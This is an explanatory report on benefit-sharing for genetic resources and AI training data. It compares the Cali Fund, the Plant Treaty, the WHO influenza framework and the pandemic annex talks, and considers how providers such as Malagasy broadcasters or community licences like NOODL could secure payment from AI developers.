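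The Afribiota project, which studies stunted growth in children, had this problem even though no company was involved. Its permits and waivers covered only its own study of gut microbes, so it needed new ones to share stored samples with other scientists. The authorities granted them only because the original consent forms had mentioned long-term storage and sharing with third parties. Otherwise the project would have had to go back to the participants or not share the samples.

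Asking about later uses at the start therefore takes little effort and can prevent trouble, but it weakens consent if the form is so broad that people can't tell what they are agreeing to. One solution is to allow further academic research in advance and require a new agreement for commercial use. The provider then keeps a say in the decision it probably cares about most, and other scientists don't have to seek permission again for academic work.

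In health emergencies, Spain can grant provisional access immediately, on condition that the user agrees terms within six months. A user who doesn't must hand over the net profits from that period. Spain has used this procedure once. A similar rule would let ordinary research begin quickly, but a university with no profits would lose little by never agreeing terms, so Spain would need another penalty.

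In draft findings reproduced by IIFB, the secretariat calls for wider use of simplified procedures and more work on changes of purpose and transfers to third parties. It also notes that the Protocol does not oblige countries to regulate such transfers. A laboratory's promise may therefore not bind a company that later receives its samples, unless national law or the contract requires it.

### Who would lose access to AI data

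Website owners can already ask crawlers not to visit their sites, and a consent treaty would turn many of these requests into legal duties. The permit evidence suggests that small laboratories would find it harder to comply than large AI developers would. The comparison is imperfect because a laboratory can copy a web page far more easily than it can collect a plant, and public archives of older pages would remain available.

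Suppose a university in Madagascar wants to train a model on recent Malagasy text and relies on Common Crawl's public copies. If a news site blocks Common Crawl's crawler, the university loses access to its new articles, while a large developer can pay the site for a licence. If the licence costs 5,000 dollars to negotiate, that is a tenth of a 50,000-dollar research grant but only 0.00005 percent of the 10 billion dollars that the developer in the earlier examples takes in each year.

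Researchers who work on languages with little online text would have fewer website owners to contact. At the earlier figure of 20 dollars per website, contacting the owners of 200 Malagasy sites would cost only 4,000 dollars. Some of these researchers also belong to the community that speaks the language and know the owners personally.

But each refusal or unanswered letter would hurt researchers with little text more. A developer that lost half of 5 trillion English tokens would still have 2.5 trillion, while a group that lost half of a 10-million-token corpus might be unable to find any more. Researchers with both small budgets and little text would probably bear the greatest burden, unless the text's owners want to help them.

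A research exemption would reduce this burden but also make the treaty easy to avoid. If the exemption covered every nonprofit that collects text, a developer could download Common Crawl's copies and owe nothing. The same would happen if a university built a Malagasy corpus under the exemption and put it online without conditions.

Basing the duty on later commercial use would close this gap better than basing it on whether the original collector was a business. The university could gather the text for research without a full agreement, and a developer would need one before selling a model trained on it. The conditions would have to bind anyone who received the dataset or a model the university released, since a company could build on the model without downloading the text. This could conflict with open science, much as access rules can conflict with the naming code for bacteria. A researcher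 who has promised to restrict a dataset cannot publish in a journal that requires it to be available for anyone to use.

Preference data would again be easier to manage. A university that pays 50 Malagasy speakers to compare a model's answers could ask each of them beforehand whether other universities may reuse the judgements and whether companies may. It could be impossible to find the same 50 people five years later to ask for permission.

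## What happened when governments set up a common fund for genetic data?

Governments ask companies to pay into the Cali Fund for their use of genetic data, and by October 2026 the fund had collected $7,085. Anyone can still download the data freely, so scientists avoid the permits and delays that the Nagoya Protocol can bring. Biological AI models are trained on the same data, which makes the fund the closest precedent for charging AI developers for their training data.

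### Why a download needs no permit

A sequencing machine reads the order of the letters in an organism's DNA and saves it as a text file. A laboratory can use that file to look for useful genes, compare them with others, or order a copy of the DNA from a supplier. In January 2020, Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of a new coronavirus online. The US company Moderna used the sequence to settle the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days, and the first volunteer received a dose in March. Moderna did not need a sample from China, so it needed neither a permit nor a benefit-sharing contract.

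The same can happen with the Kerala leaves once a botanist publishes their DNA sequences, as journals generally require. Mongabay's *We are walking a long path* (2024) reports that drug, biotechnology and cosmetics companies have searched open databases for free, and that many have made large profits from the resulting products.

Scientists defended the open databases because the data is most useful when they can search all of it at once. For example, a laboratory in Madagascar that finds an unknown bacterium on diseased cassava can compare its DNA with public sequences from nearly every country and get a list of close matches within minutes. If each country had to consent to the use of its sequences, that search could require more than a hundred permits. The laboratory could not apply only for the permits it needed, because it would not know which sequences mattered until it had searched.

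Moderna's vaccine supports both this defence and the complaint against free use. A six-month negotiation over the sequence would have taken longer than the time between its publication and the first trial. But the scientists argue mainly against requiring permission, and a charge on a company's later sales would not have slowed Moderna's design work or the search in Madagascar.

### How two decisions separated payment from access

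In December 2022, the Convention's members met in Montreal and agreed, in Decision 15/9, to create a multilateral mechanism for sharing the benefits of digital sequence information (DSI), including a global fund. They accepted that tracking every sequence was not practical. They also wanted a system that was consistent with open access to data, did not hinder research, and brought in more than it cost to run.

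They settled most of the details in Cali, Colombia, on 1 November 2024. The text of Decision 16/2, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), lists seven sectors whose companies may benefit from DSI:

- pharmaceuticals
- food and health supplements
- cosmetics
- animal and plant breeding
- biotechnology
- laboratory equipment for sequencing and using DSI
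- information, scientific and technical services related to DSI, including AI

The list is indicative, so a company outside these sectors might still use DSI, and one inside them might not.

Only larger companies should pay, meaning those that exceed at least two of three thresholds, averaged over the previous three years: 20 million dollars in total assets, 50 million in sales and 5 million in profit. They should contribute 1 percent of their profits or 0.1 percent of their revenue each year, though these rates are indicative too. NatureFinance's *Five Key Takeaways* notes that the decision exempts universities, public research institutions and others that use DSI without benefiting from it directly.

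Because the decision uses the word "should", a company breaks no rule by ignoring the fund. Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks, notes that the decision contains non-binding elements. The decision invites governments to pass laws or offer incentives to get companies to pay, but does not require them to.

Under this system, a company's contribution depends on its revenue, not on which sequences it uses or how many, so nobody has to trace a product back to Kerala. This removes most of the paperwork that makes permits expensive. But providers lose their leverage, because a company that pays nothing can keep downloading sequences.

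### What two companies would owe

A hypothetical drug company has revenue of $10 billion and a profit of $2 billion. A hypothetical AI developer has the same revenue but loses $2 billion. The developer sells a model that designs proteins, so it belongs to one of the listed sectors. Its loss does not exempt it, because its assets and sales both exceed the thresholds.

| Company | 0.1% of revenue | 1% of profit | Lower amount |
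|---|---|---|---|
| Drug company with a 2 billion dollar profit | 10 million dollars | 20 million dollars | 10 million dollars |
| AI developer with a 2 billion dollar loss | 10 million dollars | 0 | 0 |

Decision 16/2 lists the two rates as alternatives, without a rule for choosing between them. If companies choose for themselves, each would pay the smaller of 0.1 percent of its revenue and 1 percent of its profit, or nothing if it made a loss. The two amounts are equal when profit is 10 percent of revenue, and the profit rate is cheaper below that margin.

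The AI developer could therefore train on every public sequence, sell $10 billion of services and owe nothing. Charging everyone on revenue would close this gap but would be harder on businesses with thin margins. A seed company with $1 billion in revenue and $10 million in profit would owe $1 million, a tenth of its profit, instead of $100,000.

The thresholds also favour young AI companies. A company that has raised $200 million but sells almost nothing exceeds only the asset limit, so it owes nothing. If its annual sales then go from zero to $20 million to $100 million, its three-year average is $40 million, still below the sales limit. This protects start-ups, as defenders of open data would want, but it also means that a successful developer starts paying some years after it collected the data.

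A larger dispute is over which revenue counts. Just before ministers met in Yerevan on 28 October 2026, the COP17 Presidency asked them in its *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)* whether companies should pay on their total revenue or could choose to count only products that use DSI. If 2 percent of the AI developer's revenue came from biology, counting only those products would reduce its payment at the revenue rate from $10 million to $200,000.

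Alphabet shows why companies care. It owns Google DeepMind, which trained its AlphaFold models partly on public sequence data to predict protein shapes. Alphabet took in about 350 billion dollars in 2024, mostly from advertising. At 0.1 percent of total revenue, it would owe about 350 million dollars, nearly all of it on revenue unrelated to genes.

Counting only relevant products brings back part of the tracing problem that the members had tried to avoid, although it looks fairer. Somebody would have to decide which products used DSI, and outsiders would mostly have to trust the company's account. Deciding would be especially hard with a general AI model, since the same subscription pays for help with protein design and with emails. A levy on AI training data would avoid this difficulty if it covered all of a developer's model revenue, because every answer a model gives depends on training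 data of some kind.

### Open sequences and negotiated collection

Evo 2, the model trained on DNA from more than 100,000 species, came out in February 2025, the same month the Cali Fund opened. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, developed it with the chipmaker Nvidia and scientists at several universities. They used public sequences and released the model for anyone to download.

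It is hard to say who should pay for Evo 2. The Arc Institute and the universities probably owe nothing, since they do research and do not sell the model. Nvidia sells the chips that such models run on, so it may benefit indirectly. A drug company could use Evo 2 to design a new protein without ever opening a sequence database, and it would clearly benefit from DSI that someone else had downloaded. The Convention's members have not yet agreed on what "direct and indirect use" means, and their definition will determine whether later users of an open model have to pay.

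Basecamp Research negotiates before it collects most of its data, so its providers can refuse, and their contracts promise them part of any profit. The communities that Evo 2's sequences came from have no such contract.

One advantage of the Cali Fund for those communities is that its money could reach them even if nobody ever sampled them or their sequences led to no products. A Basecamp provider, by contrast, gets a share of profits only if products succeed, and it depends on the company to connect those products to its samples.

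A company could also fall under both systems. Suppose a company like Basecamp has 100 million dollars in revenue and 20 million in profit, has promised its providers 5 percent of profits, and also uses public databases. It would owe the providers 1 million dollars, and the fund would ask for another 100,000 dollars at the revenue rate, with no deduction for the first payment. The extra cost is modest, but a company that already pays for samples may find it unfair that a competitor relying entirely on free data is asked for the same 100,000.

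A fund for AI training data could likewise cover web text, and a language council could still negotiate its own terms for unpublished recordings. But developers would then have the same complaint about paying twice.

### Three small payments

*Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, lists everyone who had paid by 20 October 2026. The British company Prozomix gave 5,000 dollars, the Belgian company E-BIOM gave 1,085, and TierraViva AI, also British, gave 1,000. Two others had pledged a total of 3,571 dollars. The fund's designers had mentioned a possible billion dollars a year, while permits under the Nagoya Protocol, despite their faults, bring in about 6.2 million.

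Judging by the amounts, probably none of the three was a company expected to pay under the decision. If they paid at the revenue rate, their annual revenues were about 5 million, 1.1 million and 1 million dollars. A company with 50 million dollars in sales and 5 million in profit would owe 50,000 dollars under either rate, seven times the total the fund had received.

To raise a billion dollars a year at 0.1 percent of revenue, companies with a combined annual revenue of a trillion dollars would have to take part. That figure is plausible for seven industries that include pharmaceuticals. The forecast failed because it was based on the revenue of those industries, and hardly any of their companies chose to pay.

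### Why companies stayed away

Companies worry about paying twice, because some countries' access laws cover sequence data and a payment to the Cali Fund does not cancel a claim under those laws. The fund is supposed to issue contributors certificates, but companies want to know that national authorities will accept them.

The double payment may be fairly small. Suppose a country charges 1 percent of sales on a medicine developed from one of its species' sequences, and the drug company sells 200 million dollars' worth. The company owes that country 2 million dollars, while only 200,000 dollars of its 10-million-dollar contribution to the fund is for the same medicine. The company mostly loses the legal certainty it expected in return for contributing, since it could give the fund 10 million dollars and still face claims from any number of countries.

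The drug industry also disputes the reasoning behind the fund. Guilherme Cintra of the International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations told AFP that the mechanism overlaps with existing law and rests on "inaccurate assumptions" about how companies use data to discover medicines. He has a point about a charge on total revenue, because much drug research starts from human genes, which the Convention does not cover, and some medicines depend little on sequence data. But other medicines depend on sequence data from microbes or viruses, so his objection is a better argument for a narrower charge than for no charge.

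According to Vishaish Uppal of WWF-India, companies' main objection is the lack of safeguards on how the money will be spent. This is a reasonable concern about a new fund, but it does not explain why companies have not paid even small amounts to establish good relations with it.

The fund's defenders put more of the blame on governments. Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a think tank in Paris, told AFP that a company may well ask why it should pay when its competitors do not. Pakhi Das of the environmental group Plant-for-the-Planet said no country had a law encouraging contributions or was even discussing one. Landry also thinks the small receipts alone do not show whether the mechanism has failed.

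Her explanation fits the evidence better than the industry's. Ten million dollars is half a percent of the drug company's 2-billion-dollar profit, so most large companies could afford to pay. They differ in how much they use sequences and how many national laws they face, yet AFP names no large company among the contributors. They are all free to decline without legal penalty. Better certificates might persuade some, but nobody can tell how many until at least a few countries require or reward payment.

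Campaigners object for almost the opposite reason. Third World Network, a research and advocacy group based in Malaysia, has long argued that databases should make users identify themselves and accept benefit-sharing terms. In *CBD COP17*, John and Chandrashekar (2026) asked the group's Nithin Balakrishnan what the dispute means for India's farmers, researchers and Indigenous communities, and for access to medicines. When the Yerevan conference closed, the CBD Alliance, a network of civil society groups, warned that the mechanism must not become another way to extract and sell the South's genetic resources without consent or accountability (Forest & Finance, *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17*, 2026). It asked for provider countries and communities to have "a real voice" in how DSI is generated, accessed, governed and used.

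Registration would burden scientists much less than permits. GISAID, a database for influenza and coronavirus sequences, already requires users to give their names and agree to its terms, and scientists around the world use it. The Madagascar laboratory could register once and search as often as it liked. A registered company would also find it harder to deny that it used DSI. But the terms would have to apply to every copy of the data, and the largest public databases have let people download sequences anonymously for decades. Developers could still train on those older copies.

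Industry wants a payment to settle all claims, while these campaigners want providers to keep claims that money alone cannot settle. A certificate that gave companies complete protection would probably raise more money, but it would also remove more of the claims the campaigners are defending. Mensch's levy on AI developers likewise offers them protection from lawsuits over training data in return for payment.

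### What the Yerevan conference had before it

Government negotiators first tried to resolve these disputes at a preparatory meeting in Nairobi, held on 4–12 August according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 July* (2026). One group discussed other ways of calculating payments, transparency about digital sequence information, and how to review the mechanism. The group's co-chair said that opinions differed most on the payments, according to a United Nations transcript.

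By late October, the ministers in Yerevan had to decide whether the fund should start working fully and improve its rules later, or wait for better rules. For instance, they had to decide whether to issue interim certificates or have the next conference carry out a review before any contributor received one, and whether to distribute money under the experts' formula immediately or refine it first.

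The conference's President proposed a mixture in a draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries approved all the major negotiating texts by the end of the meeting on 31 October. The table shows the terms of the President's draft, which delegates may have changed before adopting a decision.

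| Issue | The President's proposal | Left for later |
|---|---|---|
| Rates | Keep 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue as indicative rates | A study of the rates goes to a preparatory meeting |
| Revenue that counts | Collect views and commission a study on charging by product or service | Whether to add this option |
| Certificates | Issue annual certificates for a transitional period | Their legal effect in each country |
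| Working group | Set up a group open to all members, if money is available | Recommendations to the 2028 conference |
| Allocation | Let the fund's steering committee distribute money early if the fund reaches 150 million dollars | A permanent formula |

The draft would keep the rates but leave most of the disputed questions open until the next conference, in Quito in 2028. An AI developer deciding in 2027 whether to contribute would not know what "indirect use" covers, or whether it could count only its biological products when calculating its contribution.

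Interim certificates would help somewhat. Every contributor would get a receipt, but only users whose payments met the mechanism's terms would get a certificate. However, the draft leaves national access laws and existing contracts intact, and includes a question for governments about what they would need to do to give certificates legal effect. A company could therefore pay, receive its certificate and still face a claim in India or Brazil. Leaving national laws intact protects the rights of countries that do not want an international fund to replace those laws, but it does not resolve the industry's main complaint.

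The draft does not make contributions compulsory. It gives willing companies a better reason to pay but does little about Landry's problem of competitors who do not pay. The conference's closing press release, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), lists nearly 2 billion dollars of new biodiversity funding but does not mention the Cali Fund.

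### Who would get the first 150 million dollars

If fifteen companies with annual revenue of 10 billion dollars each paid at the revenue rate, the fund would reach 150 million dollars in one year. At the pace of its first 20 months, the fund would take about 35,000 years to reach that amount.

The President's draft would give half of the money to developing countries and countries moving from planned to market economies, and half to Indigenous peoples and local communities, for needs they identify themselves. One tenth of the communities' half, 7.5 million dollars, would go to communities in developed countries, such as the Sámi in Norway. The draft would divide the rest of that half by the formula it uses for governments.

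| How the money is divided | To countries (million dollars) | To Indigenous peoples and local communities (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Equally among eligible countries (20%) | 15 | 13.5 |
| By income per person, with more for poorer countries (10%) | 7.5 | 6.75 |
| By a biodiversity index (70%) | 52.5 | 47.25 |
| Reserved for communities in developed countries | 0 | 7.5 |
| Total | 75 | 75 |

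The biodiversity index comes from the Global Environment Facility, which uses it to divide its own funding. Because the index determines how most of the money is divided, a country with many species could receive far more than a poorer country with few.

As an illustration, if 140 countries were eligible and Madagascar got 1 percent of the money divided by income and 2 percent of the money divided by the index, its government would receive about 1.23 million dollars, made up of about 107,000 from the equal shares, 75,000 for income and 1.05 million for biodiversity. Its communities would receive nine tenths as much, about 1.11 million. A country with the same income share but only 0.1 percent of the index would receive about 235,000 dollars for its government and 211,000 for its communities.

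These sums would be useful compared with what most countries have received under the Nagoya Protocol. But Madagascar's share would be the same whether companies had used thousands of sequences from its species or none. The periwinkle would affect that share only through the country's biodiversity score.

The healers might not receive the money directly, either. The draft allows payments through national authorities, institutions that communities choose, or both, in line with national law. A government that distrusts its Indigenous organisations could insist on handling the money itself. Communities would then depend on it to pass on the half that the formula reserves for them.

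The steering committee's permission to distribute money early would also expire when the Quito conference ends. If the fund held 149 million dollars by then, the committee could not have paid out any of it under this rule, and everyone would have to wait until the members agreed on a permanent formula.

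## Why do some pooled systems collect benefits when others do not?

Companies seem to pay when they will need more material later and the pool can refuse to supply it. The Cali Fund asked companies to pay for data they could download anyway, and it collected almost nothing. Legal force alone does not explain who pays. Influenza vaccine makers and related companies have paid the World Health Organization (WHO) well over 200 million dollars since 2012, under a framework that does not bind states. The Plant Treaty does bind its members, but the companies that use its seeds have paid less than 1 million dollars.

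### Seven million samples and six paying companies

The Plant Treaty pools seeds and other plant material from 35 groups of food crops, including wheat and rice, and 29 forage plants. A breeder who wants a sample asks a gene bank (a store of seeds kept for breeding and research) and accepts the Standard Material Transfer Agreement, a contract with the same terms for everyone. The breeder does not have to negotiate a price or apply for a permit.

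This has made access easy. According to FAO's *Report on Implementation and Operations of the Multilateral System* (2025), providers had sent more than 7 million samples under 116,763 contracts by August 2025, or about 17 contracts a day since 2007. Recipients in countries outside the treaty signed 10,449 of these contracts. Wheat made up 43 percent of the material.

Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–29 November 2025* (2025) describes the contract's two payment options. Under the main option, a company owes 0.77 percent of its gross sales of a new product containing the material if it restricts others from using that product for research and breeding, as a patent can. Otherwise, payment is voluntary. Under the alternative, the company pays 0.5 percent of its sales of all products of that crop, whether or not they contain the material or are restricted.

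Suppose a company sells 50 million dollars' worth of wheat seed a year, including 10 million dollars' worth of a variety it bred from one sample. If it patents the variety, it owes 77,000 dollars a year under the main option or 250,000 under the alternative. If it leaves the variety open to other breeders, it owes nothing. The alternative is cheaper only when restricted products containing pool material make up more than about 65 percent of the company's sales of that crop.

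Few companies have owed anything. FAO's *Benefit-sharing Fund* (2025) lists six payers, which had contributed $824,680 by May 2025, or about 12 cents per sample. Nunhems, a Dutch vegetable seed company, paid 89 percent of that total. Governments gave $33.1 million, 90 percent of the fund's income, and most of that came from Norway and Italy.

These receipts understate what users contribute. A company that leaves its variety open to other breeders pays nothing, but it lets them build on its work, as the contract's designers wanted. New varieties also take years to develop, so some payments may still come, though after 18 years this is a less convincing explanation for low receipts than it once was.

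The fund has still paid for useful work, mostly with government money. It has spent 35 million dollars on 108 projects in 78 developing countries since 2009, according to FAO's *The Benefit-sharing Fund* (2025). FAO says one round of 19 projects benefited more than 230,000 people, including farmers and breeders, through better varieties, training and local seed supplies.

### Why the reform failed in Lima

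Members had been trying to raise user payments since 2013, but when they met in Lima in November 2025, they still disagreed about three things. Most developing countries wanted every user to take a subscription, paying regularly for access to the whole pool, while many developed countries wanted to keep the option of paying for single samples. Developed countries also wanted the pool to cover more crops, which many developing countries resisted, citing national sovereignty. Finally, many developed countries opposed dealing with DSI in the contract because it had no agreed definition.

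On the last evening the chair, Alwin Kopše of Switzerland, proposed that members adopt a revised contract immediately but not put it into effect until they had settled its payment rates and the list of crops at their next session. Switzerland, Norway, the United States, Canada and several others supported the plan. India, speaking for the developing countries of Asia, Latin America and the Near East, objected to the payment structure, the terms on DSI and the confidentiality clauses. It also complained that the text had been drafted in closed meetings and released late and only in English. Uganda objected on behalf of Africa.

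The plan failed because the treaty's members decide by consensus and did not reach it. They noted the plan in the meeting's report, and the old contract stays in force. Third World Network had argued that the changes to the contract offered little improvement. Developing countries also had reason to be cautious because the new contract left the prices blank.

A subscription would have fixed two faults in the present formula: companies would pay before they had a product, and nobody would have to check which varieties contained which samples. But withholding samples would still have put little pressure on companies that already had seeds, because they could multiply them and keep breeding. A subscription is worth most to a company that expects to need samples it does not yet have.

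### From Indonesia's refusal to the influenza framework

Influenza viruses change quickly, so vaccine makers regularly need new ones. For decades, countries have sent samples to a network of laboratories that WHO coordinates. The laboratories identify which strains are spreading and prepare versions that companies can grow to make vaccines. WHO updates its advice on seasonal vaccines twice a year.

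Before 2011, the countries that supplied the samples had no claim to the vaccines. In late 2006 Indonesia, where H5N1 bird flu had killed dozens of people, learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, stopped sending samples to the network. Indonesia argued that it had sovereign rights over viruses found on its territory and that its people probably could not afford the vaccine. Strobeyko gives this situation as an example of why a state may be reluctant to share a virus.

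Indonesia's refusal to share its influenza samples gave it leverage because scientists elsewhere needed them to follow how the virus was changing. The refusal also made the virus harder to monitor, for Indonesians as well as everyone else. After four years of talks, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011.

Under the framework, WHO asks companies for two kinds of benefit. Makers of influenza vaccines, medicines and diagnostic tests that use the network share an annual contribution of 28 million dollars, about half of what the network cost to run in 2010, with larger sellers paying more. Most of the money goes to strengthening laboratories and disease monitoring, and WHO keeps some for responding to a pandemic. Full payment for 2013 to 2025 would have totaled 364 million dollars. WHO has received less, but one year's full contribution is 34 times what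 Plant Treaty users have paid altogether.

The other benefit is a claim on future products. Before a company outside the network receives an influenza virus that could cause a pandemic, it signs a contract with WHO. A vaccine maker must choose at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10 percent of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced, reserving at least 10 percent for WHO at an affordable price, or licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. WHO has estimated that these contracts would give it more than 400 million doses.

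That promise is untested because there has been no influenza pandemic since the framework began. In an emergency, a government could block exports from a vaccine factory on its territory, whatever the company had signed. The annual payments are better evidence, since WHO has already received and spent much of the money.

### What the Pandemic Agreement would add

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 to extend this kind of exchange to other pathogens. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 percent of their vaccines, medicines and tests available to WHO during a pandemic, donating at least 10 percent of their output and offering the rest of WHO's share at affordable prices.

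The details are to be set out in the annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which is holding up the agreement. WHO's members missed their first deadline for the annex, in May 2026, and got another year.

*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two proposed models, one from the Africa Group and one from the European Union. Both would link existing laboratories, attach a permanent identifier to each sample and its sequences, and have users accept binding terms. They differ on how early those terms should apply and who should hold the data.

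| Issue | Africa Group and many developing countries | European Union and other developed countries |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Standard contracts attached to the annex, with duties from the moment of access | Minimum requirements in the annex; duties that depend on the user and purpose |
| Databases | Countries or regional bodies keep the raw data | Existing databases continue under common rules |
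| User registration | Users identify themselves and accept an access agreement | Several routes to the data, including existing open ones |

More than 80 countries proposed draft contracts in December 2025. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that strict duties from the start of research could slow scientists down, burden small companies and push users to get pathogens elsewhere. The permit delays under the Nagoya Protocol make this a serious objection. But under the EU's alternative, a company that has already downloaded a sequence has less reason to agree to generous terms later. In May 2026 members told the negotiators to produce "legally binding contracts" for companies to sign with WHO, which makes a purely voluntary scheme less likely.

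They also disagree about when a country must share. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that many countries, especially developed ones, want countries to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a dangerous pathogen. Others want to assess the risk first, since a new virus found in a remote animal population may threaten nobody. One delegate from a developing country said that without access contracts and benefits early in an outbreak, such countries would not accept a duty to share. Ramakrishnan writes for Third World Network, which supports the developing countries' side, but the delegate's position is clear enough.

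The November 2026 session opened with the same dispute. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) quotes Pakistan's answer to the argument that companies can get sequences anyway: "Availability somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access". Indonesia, now speaking for a group of 33 mostly developing countries, said no country wanted to depend on charity in the next pandemic. The session ended on 13 November without an agreed annex, and WHO now hopes to put one before its members in May 2027.

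Pakistan's argument is plausible for a company that wants legal certainty or a physical sample to check its results, but weaker for a company in a hurry. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine from a publicly available sequence, so anyone offering it a contract afterwards would have had little to withhold.

### Does the power to refuse explain payment?

| Feature | Plant Treaty | Influenza framework | Pandemic Agreement |
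|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls access | Gene banks, which supply samples on standard terms | WHO's laboratory network | Undecided |
| What users sign | The same contract for every transfer | A contract with WHO for viruses that could cause a pandemic | Contracts with WHO, with terms undecided |
| What they owe | A share of seed sales, but nothing required for most open varieties | A share of 28 million dollars a year; vaccine makers also promise products or technology | Up to 20% of production in a pandemic, and money on terms still undecided |
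| What they have delivered | 824,680 dollars | Well over 200 million dollars; more than 400 million doses promised | Nothing yet |

The influenza framework fits the explanation well. A vaccine maker needs new viruses every year because old strains lose their value, and the WHO network is the most reliable source, whereas a wheat breeder may need a sample only once. Gene banks also have to supply anyone who accepts the contract, and the breeder can often find similar material in its own collection or in a competitor's variety.

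But in the influenza case, the threat of losing access to viruses is mostly implicit. The framework separates the annual contribution from the virus contract, so a company that misses a payment does not automatically lose its supply. Companies may pay mainly to keep a useful network running and stay on good terms with it. The framework's definition of biological material leaves out sequence data. As it becomes easier to build a virus from its sequence, the network will have less to withhold. If companies pay because they could lose access, payments should then become harder to collect.

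Having few users could also help a system collect benefits. Only a few dozen companies make influenza vaccines, so WHO can find them all and each can see whether its competitors pay. The Plant Treaty had 23,885 separate recipients, according to FAO's *Report of the Secretary* (2025). But many of these are public researchers, and a handful of companies dominate commercial seed sales. If having a few large users were enough, the treaty should have collected more from them.

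Fear of bird flu, and then the 2009 influenza pandemic, surely helped governments agree on the framework. That fear explains less well why companies kept paying in years without a flu emergency. Covid-19 was far more urgent, yet governments still have not finished the annex. Urgency can even weaken a providing country's bargaining position, because withholding a virus during an outbreak puts its own people at risk.

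Reputation probably plays some part. Seed industry associations have voluntarily given the Plant Treaty's fund 1.4 million dollars, more than companies have paid under the contract. But FAO recorded no such gifts in the two years before its June 2025 report, although it publishes the names of nearly all its donors. Drug companies also have reputations to protect, but this has not brought the Cali Fund a large contributor. Vaccine makers are in a different position because their main customers are often the governments that adopted the framework, whereas seed companies sell mostly to farmers, who may never have heard of the Plant Treaty.

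The payment formula is the rival explanation that is hardest to rule out. The influenza framework sets a total and divides it among companies, whereas the Plant Treaty gives a breeder a legal way to pay nothing. If the Lima meeting had adopted compulsory subscriptions, a few years of receipts might have shown whether a better formula could raise money without much power to refuse access. Because the two systems differ in both their formulas and their power to refuse, comparing them cannot separate the effects. The power to refuse is probably an important part of the explanation, but a system may also need a formula without an easy exit and customers who care about the rules.

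### Which AI data could providers refuse?

A pooled system's ability to collect benefits from AI developers depends on whether they will have to come back for more data. Nobody can withhold text that developers have already copied. A provider of new data can refuse the first delivery, but its bargaining power after that depends on how quickly the data goes out of date.

For example, a group of Malagasy radio stations could record new conversations, keep the recordings on its own servers and supply them only to developers that sign its contract. A developer building a voice assistant would have few substitutes for them at first. But a language changes much more slowly than influenza, so five-year-old recordings remain useful, and each new batch adds less than the one before.

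Suppose the first 1,000 hours of recordings reduce the assistant's errors from 40 words in 100 to 20, and the next 1,000 hours reduce them to 17. If each one-word reduction is worth 10,000 dollars to the developer, the first batch is worth 200,000 dollars and the second only 30,000. Stations that give away the first batch to attract a customer can later threaten to withhold only 30,000 dollars' worth of improvement. They would do better to agree at the start on payments that continue for as long as the developer uses the recordings.

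Archives that are not online, such as court records or old radio tapes, resemble seeds even more closely. Their holder can refuse to provide the first copy, but a developer needs only one. The holder of a growing archive has more to bargain with. A newspaper, for example, can withhold future articles, which a model needs to answer questions about current events, though competing papers may report the same facts.

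Expert annotation is the kind of training data most like influenza viruses. Suppose Malagasy doctors compare a model's answers about diabetes and periwinkle tea. The developer's next model will make different mistakes, and the doctors' comparisons will be less useful where they cover answers it would never give. This gives the developer a reason to return to the doctors. A single doctor has little bargaining power because the contractor can hire another, but a medical association could negotiate for its members. It would still have to compete with Malagasy doctors abroad and with AI systems that judge answers more cheaply.

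Ongoing user feedback also loses value as models change, but the developer controls its collection through its own product, and one person among millions who stops rating responses makes no difference. A large customer has more power. For example, a health ministry with 50,000 staff could forbid the developer to train on the staff's conversations and ratings unless the developer accepted the ministry's terms.

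Providers could keep more control by adapting the Africa Group's approach to pathogens. The radio stations could let a developer train its model on the stations' servers without downloading the recordings. This would stop the developer from sharing or reusing the recordings without permission. The developer could still take the trained model away, so refusing further training would not undo the training already done.

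All these providers would also have to act together, as the countries that share the frog would. If one station sells its recordings cheaply, the others lose much of their bargaining power. Refusing could also leave Malagasy speakers without a voice assistant that works in their language.

Once text has been copied, a country can refuse only the right to sell the model trained on it. A country with a large market could require developers to pay before they do business there, as Mensch's levy would in Europe. Madagascar would find it hard to do this alone, because a developer might leave so small a market.

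## What do existing licences and national laws for training data show?

India and Brazil have markets large enough to make leaving costly for AI developers, but neither country has yet collected a royalty on AI training. Their royalty plans were still waiting for legislation in the second half of 2026. Some communities have adopted their own licences, and the clearest success so far is a Māori broadcaster that never handed over its recordings. Japan lets developers train without paying, and the European Union lets copyright owners opt out but gives them no royalty.

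### Different terms for richer countries

Standard open licences, such as those from Creative Commons, give a student in Nairobi and a multinational company the same permissions. The company has far more computing power, so it can often turn a dataset into a product before anyone local does. Legal scholars Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino designed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) to correct this imbalance for African language data.

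Suppose the Malagasy radio stations release their recordings under NOODL. CIPIT, the Nairobi research centre that helped create the licence, summarises its terms in *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*. Under those terms, the stations would be the dataset provider, and a university in Nairobi could use, modify and share the recordings for free. It would have to credit the stations, put any modified version under the same licence, and share it only within developing countries.

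A developer in California would have the same duties, and before using the recordings it would also have to deliver whatever benefit the stations have asked for. This can be a royalty, but it can also be computing power, training or a role in developing the system (Tarkowski, 2026, *An experiment in equitable data licensing*). Like the Nagoya Protocol, the licence sets no amount, but under the licence the provider states what it wants in advance.

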